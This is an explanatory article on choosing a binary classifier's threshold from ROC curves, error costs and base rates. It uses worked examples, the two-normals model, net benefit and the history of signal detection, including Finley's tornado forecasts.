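# Choosing a classifier by expected payoff: ROC curves, error costs and base rates

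## What does a ROC curve show, and what does it leave out?

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. A bank uses one to separate fraudulent card payments from honest ones, and a radiologist uses one to separate scans that show a tumour from scans that don't. Few classifiers are perfect, and most are adjustable. If the bank requires stronger evidence of fraud before it stops a payment, it will stop fewer honest customers but let more fraud through. A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, is a graph of a classifier's results at every setting.

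The method comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Provost and Fawcett recount in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that it was already common in medical diagnosis when machine-learning researchers took it up. Metz (1979) explains the name "receiver operating characteristic" in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*: whoever receives the information from a test can "operate" at any point on the curve by choosing how strict to be.

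### Four outcomes, two rates

Positive cases are the ones somebody is looking for, and they are usually rare and unwelcome. All other cases are negative. A classifier labels each case positive or negative, rightly or wrongly, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (a catch) | false positive (a false alarm) |
| Passed | false negative (a miss) | true negative |

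The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags. The miss rate is the share of positive cases that it doesn't flag, or 1 − TPR. Medical papers call the TPR sensitivity, and they usually report specificity instead of the FPR. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the classifier doesn't flag, or 1 − FPR.

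Metz gives two reasons not to judge a classifier only by how often it is right. First, if 5% of patients have a disease, a doctor who declares everyone healthy is right 95% of the time without finding a single case. Second, two tests can be right equally often but make different errors. Metz imagines 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill. One test finds 140 of the ill and raises 100 false alarms; another finds 80 and raises 40. Each classifies 1,040 patients correctly, or about 87%, but the difference between them would matter to a surgeon deciding whom to operate on.

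The TPR has only positive cases in its denominator and the FPR only negative ones, so neither rate depends on the mix of the two. The mix has its own name, the base rate (π): the share of positive cases in the population where somebody uses the classifier. Medicine calls it prevalence. It matters a great deal for precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are positive:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

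Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The classifier flags 80 of the positives and 90 of the 900 negatives, so its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR is 0.10. But only 80 of its 170 flags are correct, a precision of 0.47.

### Building the curve one case at a time

Most classifiers give each case a score, higher for cases that look more positive, rather than a direct yes or no. Someone then picks a threshold and flags every case that scores at or above it. Each threshold gives one pair (FPR, TPR), which is the classifier's operating point at that threshold.

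In a set of ten cases ranked by score, five are positive and five are negative. The threshold starts above the highest score, so the classifier flags nothing, and then moves down past one case at a time.

| Threshold | Case it newly flags | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | positive | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | positive | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | negative | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | positive | 0.2 | 0.6 |
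| 0.60 | positive | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | negative | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | negative | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | positive | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | negative | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | negative | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ROC curve plots FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Each positive case the threshold passes moves the point up by a fifth, and each negative case moves it right by a fifth, so the curve is a staircase. If a positive and a negative case share a score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. With thousands of cases, the steps become too small to see.

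Every ROC curve runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so strict that the classifier flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it is so lax that the classifier flags everything. A perfect classifier would sit in the top left corner, (0, 1), catching every positive with no false alarms. The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) shows what guessing achieves. Someone who flags 30% of cases at random will, on average, flag 30% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, which is the point (0.3, 0.3). A classifier below the diagonal does worse than guessing, but reversing all its answers makes it better than guessing.

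A point above and to the left of another is better on both kinds of error, so the graph is enough to choose between them. Along a single curve, TPR and FPR rise together, so no point is better than another on both. In the example, a threshold of 0.60 catches four of the five positives with one false alarm. Catching the fifth requires lowering the threshold to 0.30, which adds two more false alarms. The graph doesn't show whether the fifth positive is worth those false alarms. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that "the threshold is a decision parameter, not a model parameter."

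### The area under the curve

A ROC curve is usually summarized in a single number by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

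In the ten-case example, there are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair a positive with a negative. The negative at 0.80 has two positives above it, those at 0.50 and 0.40 have four each, and those at 0.20 and 0.10 have all five. The positive therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, or 0.80. The area under the curve is the same because each negative adds a column that is one fifth wide and as tall as the share of positives already flagged, which are the ones ranked above it: 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) = 0.80.

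Hanley and McNeil counted pairs this way using one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal image, the reader put 2,642 in the right order, counting each tie as half, so the AUC was 0.893. Interpreting the AUC this way requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but a precise estimate requires enough cases. Even with 109 images, the standard error was 0.032, so another sample of the same size could easily have given 0.86 or 0.92.

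The ROC curve and its AUC depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring every score changes neither. The curve therefore can't show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being positive. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of probability estimates with the same AUC, 0.825, and measured their calibration slopes, which would ideally be 1. The slopes were 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. The estimates in the first set were far too moderate, and those in the last were far too extreme.

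The AUC also combines results from every threshold, including many that nobody would use, and using it implies an assumption about error costs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, includes an example with two models built by such agents, whose AUCs are 0.7695 and 0.7471. If a team sees a million cases a month, one in a hundred of them positive, and has time to check only 5,000, the model with the higher AUC finds fewer positives (562, compared with 603).

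### How common are the positives?

Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, each have a fixed threshold, so each is a single point on the graph. A is strict, with an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 0.50. B is lax, with an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.90. B lies above A and to its right, so neither is better on both kinds of error.

Here is what they do with 100,000 cases, first at a base rate of 1% (1,000 positives) and then at 0.1% (100 positives).

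| | A at 1% | B at 1% | A at 0.1% | B at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 500 | 900 | 50 | 90 |
| Positives missed | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 990 | 9,900 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Negatives passed | 98,010 | 89,100 | 98,901 | 89,910 |
| Precision | 33.6% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

At the 1% base rate, one in three of A's flags is correct, compared with one in twelve of B's. At 0.1%, this falls to one in 21 for A and one in 112 for B. The classifiers and their points on the ROC graph are the same at both base rates.

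The arithmetic is easier in odds. At a 1% base rate, the odds of positive to negative among all cases are 1 to 99. Flagging multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, the likelihood ratio, which is 50 for A and 9 for B. The odds are therefore 50 to 99 among the cases A flags and 9 to 99 among those B flags. Most of A's flags are correct only when the base rate is above about 2%, and most of B's only when it is above 10%. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, Baygin and colleagues found that precision drops from 0.889 when half the cases are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

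The same thing happens in the ten-case example if we replace each negative case with 99 copies of itself. The base rate falls from 50% to 1%, but every FPR in the table stays the same, and so does the whole curve. At the threshold of 0.60, precision drops from four correct flags in five to four in 103.

A ROC curve does not depend on how many of the cases are positive. Analysts generally count this as a strength, and rightly, since a curve from a hospital where half the patients are ill can still be useful in a clinic where few are. But Metz cautions that the curve does depend on which positive cases are included. If early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease, a curve from a study full of advanced cases will overstate how well the test detects early ones.

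A's flags are more reliable at both base rates, but A misses half the positives, so reliability alone doesn't make it the better classifier. At a 1% base rate, switching from A to B catches 400 more positives and raises 8,910 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra catch. At 0.1%, it is about 225 for each extra catch. Whether one more catch is worth 22 false alarms depends on what happens to people after a flag or a miss, which the graph does not show.

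### What does each error cost?

Each of the four outcomes has a consequence, including the two correct ones. Catching a fraud may stop the next one, and passing an honest payment earns the bank a fee. It would be a mistake to price the errors and forget about these benefits, and the simplest way to include them is to define the cost of an error as a difference:

- C_P, the cost of a miss, is how much worse it is to pass a positive case than to flag it.
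- C_N, the cost of a false alarm, is how much worse it is to flag a negative case than to pass it.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives figures for card payments that illustrate these definitions. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, while approving one loses the full amount. Refusing an honest payment costs $20 in annoyance, while approving it earns 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 payment, C_P is therefore 1,000 + 20 = $1,020, and C_N is 20 + 20 = $40, which includes the $20 fee the bank would have earned by approving the payment.

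Error costs can be measured in units other than money, such as years of life. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* describes a hypothetical slow-growing cancer for which early detection adds half a year of life, in a population where a false positive shortens life by 0.05 years because surgery is risky. C_P is then 0.5 and C_N is 0.05. The half-year gained by detecting the cancer is the same half-year lost by missing it, so it should be counted only once.

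Double counting and similar errors are easy to make. Elkan's example is the German credit dataset, which comes with a cost table that assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. Suppose the bank has one case of each of the four outcomes. It gains 1 on the loan that is repaid, loses 5 on the default and gains nothing on the two refusals, so it ends up 4 down. If it instead lends to four people who all repay, it ends up 4 ahead. The true gap is 8, but the published table gives 6 because it measures the forgone profit and the lost loan from different baselines.

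This particular mistake doesn't change the payoff differences within a class. In a correct table, lending to a defaulter is 5 worse than refusing, and refusing a good customer is 1 worse than lending. The flawed table gives the same C_P of 5 and C_N of 1, so a loan officer could still use it to decide on an applicant, though the bank's accountants would get the wrong total from it.

Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If flagging a negative case did no harm, one could flag every case and would not need a classifier. Multiplying C_P and C_N by the same positive number changes the unit but not the decisions. For A and B, let C_P be 50 and C_N be 1, so that one miss does as much harm as fifty false alarms.

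## How do error costs and the base rate pick the threshold?

Once both errors have a cost, every operating point has one too. A case is positive with probability π, and the classifier then misses it with probability 1 − TPR. It is negative with probability 1 − π, and the classifier then raises a false alarm with probability FPR. So on average each case costs

expected cost = πC_P(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)C_N·FPR

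Correct decisions add nothing to the total, because C_P and C_N already account for them. Measured in units of the harm done by one false alarm, the expected harm per case at a base rate of 1% is 0.01 × 50 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.260 for A and 0.01 × 50 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.149 for B. B is the better choice at this base rate, because each extra catch prevents as much harm as 50 false alarms would do and brings only about 22 extra false alarms.

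Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, start from a longer formula with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes, plus an overhead for doing the test at all (money, radiation, complications). Both formulas give the same threshold, because the overhead is the same at every threshold and the four outcome costs affect the choice only through two differences, C_P and C_N. Metz and colleagues warn that adding up costs is an approximation when one of them is death, since a person can die only once, but the approximation is good if the risks are small.

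### The required slope

Suppose two operating points have the same expected cost. Moving from one to the other raises the TPR by some amount, which saves πC_P times that amount in misses. It also raises the FPR, which costs (1 − π)C_N times the increase. If the saving and the cost cancel, then

(gain in TPR) / (gain in FPR) = (1 − π)C_N / (πC_P) = m

This is the required slope, the gain in TPR needed to offset each unit of added FPR. All points on a line of slope m have the same expected cost, and Provost and Fawcett call such a line an iso-performance line. At a 1% base rate with C_P = 50 and C_N = 1, m is 0.99/0.50 = 1.98. The line from A to B has a slope of 0.40/0.09, or about 4.4, so moving from A to B lowers the expected cost.

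The required slope, m, is the number of negatives per positive multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negatives for every positive. If the two errors cost the same, m is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, m is 1/5, so the line goes from steep to nearly flat even though the classifier and the cases are the same. Because only the product matters, making positives ten times rarer has almost the same effect as cutting the cost of a miss to a tenth.

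The base rate is easy to leave out. Provost and Fawcett report that most published work on cost-sensitive classification ranked classifiers with an equation like C_N·FPR + C_P(1 − TPR), which ranks them correctly only if half the cases are positive. At a 1% base rate and a cost ratio of 50, it would put the required slope m at 0.02 when it should be 1.98. Another easy mistake is to invert the base-rate ratio, as Halpern, Albert and colleagues seem to do in the formula printed in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*. Their results don't depend on the formula, because they take the slope as given. A quick check is that the required slope must get steeper as positives get rarer.

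### Where the line touches the curve

An iso-performance line has the equation TPR = m·FPR + k, where k is its intercept on the vertical axis. Substituting this into the cost formula gives a cost of πC_P(1 − k) at every point on the line, so a higher line has a lower cost.

So the best threshold is at the point where the highest line of slope m that still reaches the ROC curve touches it. A line that cuts through the curve can't be the highest, because part of the curve lies above it and a higher line of the same slope would reach that part. If the curve is smooth and the best point isn't at either end, the line is a tangent, so the curve has slope m at that point.

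When the ROC curve is a staircase, the same line touches it at a corner. In the ten-case example, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.30 raises TPR by 0.2 and FPR by 0.4, a slope of 0.5. Half the cases are positive, so m is just C_N/C_P, and the change reduces expected cost only if a miss costs more than twice as much as a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers TPR by 0.4 and FPR by 0.2, a slope of 2, and reduces expected cost only if a false alarm costs more than twice as much as a miss. For any cost ratio in between, 0.60 is the best threshold, so the exact ratio isn't needed.

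### The slope at a threshold is a likelihood ratio

Lowering the threshold a little changes only the decisions on cases that score just below it. The TPR rises by the share of all positives that score there, and the FPR rises by the share of all negatives that score there. The slope of the ROC curve at that threshold is the first share divided by the second.

For continuous scores, these shares are proportional to the heights of two density curves, one for the positives' scores and one for the negatives'. The ratio of the heights at a score x is the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how many times more likely a positive case is than a negative one to get that score. Expected cost is lowest when we flag the cases where L(x) is greater than m. The National Academies appendix gets the same result by differentiating the expected cost with respect to the threshold and setting the derivative to zero.

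TPR/FPR is also a likelihood ratio, but it describes all the flagged cases as a group, including those that score above any sensible threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't change how those cases are classified, so TPR/FPR is the wrong ratio to compare with m.

Metz notes that if the decision maker knows both distributions and uses the test information properly, the ROC curve gets steadily less steep from left to right. A single cut-off on the score is then enough. But if the positives' scores are more spread out than the negatives', a very low score can indicate a positive case just as a very high one does. The curve then has slope m at two cut-offs, one where expected cost is at a local minimum and one where it is at a local maximum. This shape is common; the abnormal cases had the wider spread in five of the six fitted curves that Halpern and colleagues compared.

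### One model at two base rates

The simplest full example has two normal distributions with the same spread. Let the negatives' scores have mean 0 and the positives' mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of the two densities at a score x is

L(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

Setting this equal to m and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

x = 1 + ln(m)/2

The two densities are equal at x = 1, halfway between the means, so the best cut-off is 1 when m is 1. A larger m raises the best cut-off and a smaller m lowers it. With C_P/C_N = 50, a base rate of 1% gives m = 1.98 and a cut-off of 1.34, while a base rate of 0.1% gives m = 19.98 and a cut-off of 2.50. The table compares these cut-offs with some others, with cost measured in false alarms per 1,000 cases.

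| Cut-off | Slope of the curve | FPR | TPR | Cost at 1% | Cost at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 30.9% | 93% | 339 | 312 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% | 236 | 166 |
| 1.34 | 1.98 | 9.0% | 74% | 217 | 103 |
| 2.00 | 7.39 | 2.3% | 50% | 273 | 48 |
| 2.50 | 19.98 | 0.6% | 31% | 351 | 41 |
| 3.00 | 54.60 | 0.1% | 16% | 422 | 43 |

Comparing cut-offs near 1.34 shows why the cost is lowest there. In 100,000 cases at a 1% base rate, lowering the cut-off from 1.4 to 1.3 catches about 32 more positives and raises about 1,590 more false alarms. That is 49 false alarms per extra positive, just under the 50 that catching a positive is worth. Lowering the cut-off again to 1.2 adds 60 false alarms per extra positive, which is more than catching it is worth.

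At the lower base rate, the best cut-off misses more than two thirds of the positives, even though a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm. This is because only 100 of the 100,000 cases are now positive. Going back to the old cut-off of 1.34 would catch 74 of them instead of 31. That gain would justify about 2,200 extra false alarms, but the number of false alarms would rise from about 625 to nearly 9,000.

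The cost hardly changes near the best cut-off, so an error in the cost ratio can be nearly harmless. At the 1% base rate, someone who believed a miss was 36 times as bad as a false alarm, when it was really 50 times as bad, would put the cut-off at about 1.5 and have a cost of 220 instead of 217. A tenfold error in the base rate is much worse. Using a cut-off of 1.34 when 2.50 is right makes the cost two and a half times as high.

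How far the cut-off moves also depends on how good the model is. Halpern and colleagues give a general solution for normally distributed scores. When both standard deviations are 1 and the means are d apart, the cut-off is d/2 + ln(m)/d. A weaker model has a smaller d, so the same change in m moves its cut-off further. With d = 1, lowering the base rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the cut-off from 1.18 to 3.49, and the TPR falls from 43% to 0.6%.

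Radiologists' readings follow the same pattern. Halpern and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of head CT scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. The AUC was 0.986 with the history and 0.939 without it. As the required slope rises from 0.1 to 3.0, the best point for readers without the history moves from an FPR of 0.56 and a TPR of 0.97 to an FPR of 0.03 and a TPR of 0.75. For readers with the history, it moves only from an FPR of 0.18 and a TPR of 0.99 to an FPR of 0.04 and a TPR of 0.90. In the National Academies' example of a slow-growing cancer, lowering the base rate from 10% to 1% raises the required slope from 0.90 to 9.9 and moves the best point from an FPR of 17% and a TPR of 80% to an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 42%.

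### The same rule for probabilities

Some classifiers output a probability p that the case is positive. If those probabilities are calibrated, the decision needs no curve. Flagging a case has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_N, since it does harm only if the case is negative. Passing it has an expected cost of pC_P. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)C_N is less than pC_P, which is when

p > C_N / (C_N + C_P) = t*

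This is the action threshold, which is 1/51, or just under 2%, when C_P = 50 and C_N = 1. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* notes that, for a well-calibrated model, this one number can replace all four outcome values.

The base rate appears in m but not in t*, which can look like a contradiction. Bayes' rule explains it. The odds that a case is positive, once its score is known, are the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio of the score:

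p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) × L(x)

The score rule flags a case when L(x) > (1 − π)C_N/(πC_P). Multiplying both sides by π/(1 − π) gives the probability rule, p/(1 − p) > C_N/C_P, where the base rate is part of the probability p instead of the threshold.

The two-normals model gives the same answer. At a 1% base rate, a case that scores 1.34 has odds of 1/99 × 1.98 = 1/50. At 0.1%, a case that scores 2.50 has odds of 1/999 × 19.98 = 1/50. Both cases are at the action threshold. When the base rate changes, the cut-off on the raw score has to move but t* stays the same, provided someone corrects the probabilities for the new base rate. Without the correction, the model would still give a case that scores 1.34 a probability of 2%, when the true figure at the lower base rate is 0.2%.

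A threshold of 50%, which flags only the cases that are more likely positive than not, is right only if the two errors cost the same. In the two-normals model at a 1% base rate, it puts the cut-off at about 3.3. This catches fewer than one positive in ten and costs 452 per 1,000 cases, more than double the minimum. At the best cut-off, where the threshold is 2%, about 8% of flags are correct, because 2% is the probability for the weakest case still worth flagging and the other flagged cases are stronger.

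Working with probabilities also lets each case have its own costs. In Elkan's card-payment example, a $1,000 payment has a C_P of $1,020 and a C_N of $40, so the bank should refuse it if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%. For a $100 payment, the same rules give costs of $120 and $22 and a threshold of 15.5%, so no single value of m would be right for both payments.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* sets thresholds for individual patients in much the same way. The benefit of treating someone who is ill, C_P, is the value of the healthy life gained minus the price of the treatment. The loss from treating someone who is well, C_N, is the value of the healthy life lost plus that price. Suppose the healthy life gained is worth $25,000, the healthy life lost is worth $1,000 and the treatment costs $5,000. Then C_P is $20,000, C_N is $6,000 and the threshold is 23%. If the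 treatment were free, the threshold would be under 4%. The price has a large effect because it both lowers C_P and raises C_N.

### From radar to the clinic

The rule is older than machine learning. *Statistical Decision Theory* traces the modern theory of signal detection to concurrent work at MIT and the University of Michigan, and cites 1954 papers by Van Meter and Middleton and by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The practical problem was radar, where an operator or a circuit has to decide whether a noisy input contains a signal. The Michigan researchers chose which inputs should get a "yes" by maximizing the probability of a "yes" when there is a signal, minus a weight W times the probability of a "yes" when there is only noise. In our notation, this is TPR − m·FPR, the height k of the iso-performance line. Fox proved that the solution is to answer "yes" whenever the likelihood ratio is high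 enough.

According to Acoustics Today (2021), Peterson and Birdsall wrote the mathematical papers on ideal detectors at Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, helped extend this work into a general theory of how people detect and distinguish sights and sounds. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard reference.

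Metz and colleagues cite that book for the idea of expected value and applied the calculation to medical images. A radiologist looking for a lesion in a scan has much the same problem as a radar operator, except that the costs fall on a patient. Metz described the approach again in a 1978 review, *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, and later work on cut-offs, such as *Finding the Optimal Threshold*, cites him for the best point on the curve.

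Doctors also reached the probability rule separately, by starting from the treatment instead of the test. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their answer, which is that treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This threshold is t*, with B in place of C_P and H in place of C_N.

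The 1975 model is deliberately narrow. It applies, according to Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi's *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, when a patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide while the diagnosis is still uncertain. Ill patients suffer the side effects of treatment too, so B must be the benefit minus the harm from those side effects. Djulbegovic and colleagues call the model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but add that few clinicians use it, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. This gap may exist because doctors weigh harms that the model's users left out, or because they treat too many patients or too few.

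Pauker and Kassirer's first model left out the option of testing. They added it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds, where its result could change what the doctor does.

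## When does a classifier beat doing nothing?

Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds mark the range in which a medical test is worth doing. Every classifier has a similar range. Outside it, the user does better with a default policy of either flagging nothing, the point (0, 0) on the ROC graph, or flagging everything, the point (1, 1).

Flagging nothing misses every positive, so it costs πC_P per case. Flagging everything raises a false alarm on every negative, so it costs (1 − π)C_N. Flagging nothing costs less when m is above 1, or equivalently when the base rate is below t*. With C_P = 50 and C_N = 1, the two cost the same at a base rate of 1/51, just under 2%.

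### A test against each default

A classifier beats flagging nothing if

πC_P(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)C_N·FPR < πC_P

Subtracting πC_P(1 − TPR) from both sides leaves (1 − π)C_N·FPR < πC_P·TPR, so the catches must save more than the false alarms cost. Dividing by πC_P·FPR gives

TPR/FPR > m

Dividing by (1 − π)C_P·FPR instead gives π·TPR / ((1 − π)FPR) > C_N/C_P. The left side is the odds that a flagged case is positive, and the right side is t* written as odds. A classifier therefore beats flagging nothing exactly when its precision is above t*.

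The choice here is whether to flag the whole group or none of it, so TPR/FPR is the right ratio to use, although it was the wrong one for setting a threshold.

The comparison with flagging everything works the same way. The classifier is better if

πC_P(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)C_N·FPR < (1 − π)C_N

Moving the false alarms to the right side gives πC_P(1 − TPR) < (1 − π)C_N(1 − FPR), and dividing by πC_P(1 − FPR) gives

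(1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) < m

Equivalently, the share of positives among the passed cases is below t*. On the ROC graph, TPR/FPR is the slope of the line from (0, 0) to the operating point, and (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) is the slope of the line from that point to (1, 1). The classifier is worth using when m lies between the two slopes.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives both conditions for weather warnings. Medical researchers sometimes use only the comparison with flagging nothing. *Detection of MCM5 as a novel non-invasive aid for the diagnosis of endometrial and ovarian tumours* calls TPR/FPR the "actual performance" of a test and the other side of the inequality the "performance required". This comparison is enough when m is above 1, because flagging nothing is then the better default, and any classifier that beats it also beats flagging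 everything.

### Where A and B are worth using

For A, the two slopes are 0.50/0.01 = 50 and 0.50/0.99 = 0.505. For B, they are 0.90/0.10 = 9 and 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, m is the number of negatives per positive divided by 50. It equals 50 when there are 2,500 negatives per positive and 0.505 when there are about 25, so A is worth using at base rates from 0.04% to 3.8%. For B, the limits are 450 and about 5.6 negatives per positive, so it is worth using at base rates from 0.22% to 15.3%.

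The table gives the cost of each policy per 100,000 cases, counted in false alarms.

| Base rate | Flag nothing | Flag everything | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 99,980 | 1,500 | 10,098 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99,900 | 3,499 | 10,490 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 99,000 | 25,990 | 14,900 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 90,000 | 250,900 | 59,000 |
| 20% | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 500,800 | 108,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, B costs more than twice as much as doing nothing. The 90 cases it catches save 4,500, but its false alarms cost 9,990. Its precision of 0.9% is below the action threshold, while A's 4.8% is above it.

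At a 10% base rate, A instead costs nearly three times as much as flagging everything. Although 85% of its flags are correct, 5.3% of the cases it passes are positive, and any group with more than 2% positives is worth flagging.

Precision must exceed t*, so a useful classifier has to flag less than a share π·TPR/t* of cases. For B at a base rate of 0.1%, that limit is 4.6%, but B flags 10.1%, which is too many. The limit shrinks with the base rate, so a classifier for very rare events needs a very low FPR. Stephenson concludes that warnings of such events must be much rarer than the events themselves, but this depends on his assumption that the hit rate (TPR) also falls towards zero as events become more extreme, which he says is typical of forecasts. If the TPR stayed at 0.90 and t* at 2%, a classifier could flag up to 46 cases for every actual positive and still be worth using.

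A and B each have a fixed threshold. When the threshold can be changed, raising it can sometimes rescue a classifier that fails at its current setting. Stephenson works through a forecast of freezing days whose ROC curve has a slope of 10 at (0, 0) and flattens steadily to 1/10 at (1, 1). One day in 30 freezes, and protecting against a freeze costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The required slope is then 3.2, and the best threshold has an FPR of 0.08 and a TPR of 0.48. Using it cuts the average monthly cost from the loss of one unprotected freeze to about 0.81 of that loss. If fewer than one day in 91 froze, the required slope would be above 10, steeper than any part of the curve, and no threshold would beat ignoring the forecast.

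In the two-normals model, some cut-off always beats flagging nothing, because the ROC curve becomes arbitrarily steep near (0, 0). The gain can still be small. At a base rate of 0.1%, the best cut-off costs 41 per 1,000 cases, compared with 50 for flagging nothing. Keeping the cut-off that was best at a 1% base rate would be much worse than flagging nothing.

### Finley's tornadoes and Peirce's profit

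In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes across 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranges them in a table:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

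Gilbert's objection invalidates Finley's percentage but not his forecasts. Of the 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were correct, so acting on them beats doing nothing if a missed tornado is more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm. Of the 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, 23 were wrong, so the forecasts beat a permanent alert if a miss is less than 2,680/23, or about 117, times as bad. Most people living in the path of a tornado would probably put the ratio between these limits. The exact limits are doubtful because some tornadoes may have gone unrecorded. Finley himself thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts.

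Later that year the logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce answered Finley with a short paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. One of the measures he proposed was TPR − FPR, which is 0.523 for Finley's forecasts. He also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which according to Murphy was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation*, write it as

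(p·TP − l·FP)/N

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases, p is the profit from a true positive and l is the loss from a false one. With C_P for p and C_N for l, this is the saving per case over flagging nothing.

Actual profits and losses are often hard to state, especially in medicine, but their ratio is easier. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, explain that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin divided Peirce's formula by p when they introduced net benefit in 2006. In our notation,

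net benefit = π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR·t*/(1 − t*)

The factor t*/(1 − t*) equals C_N/C_P. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs when buying in euros and selling in dollars. The factor converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true positives, so net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven positives in every 100 cases with no false alarms.

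If a missed tornado is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, Finley's 72 false alarms offset 1.4 of the 28 tornadoes he caught. His net benefit is equivalent to catching 26.6 of the 51 tornadoes with no false alarms. At the same 50-to-1 ratio and a base rate of 0.1%, B's 9,990 false alarms in 100,000 cases offset 200 catches. B makes only 90 catches, so its net benefit is −110 per 100,000 cases.

Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, and a perfect classifier has a net benefit of π. A classifier with a positive net benefit is better than flagging nothing, but it may be worse than flagging everything. At a base rate of 10%, for example, A's net benefit is 4,982 per 100,000 cases, compared with 8,200 for flagging everything. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, therefore count a model as useful only at thresholds where its net benefit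 is higher than that of both flagging nothing and flagging everything.

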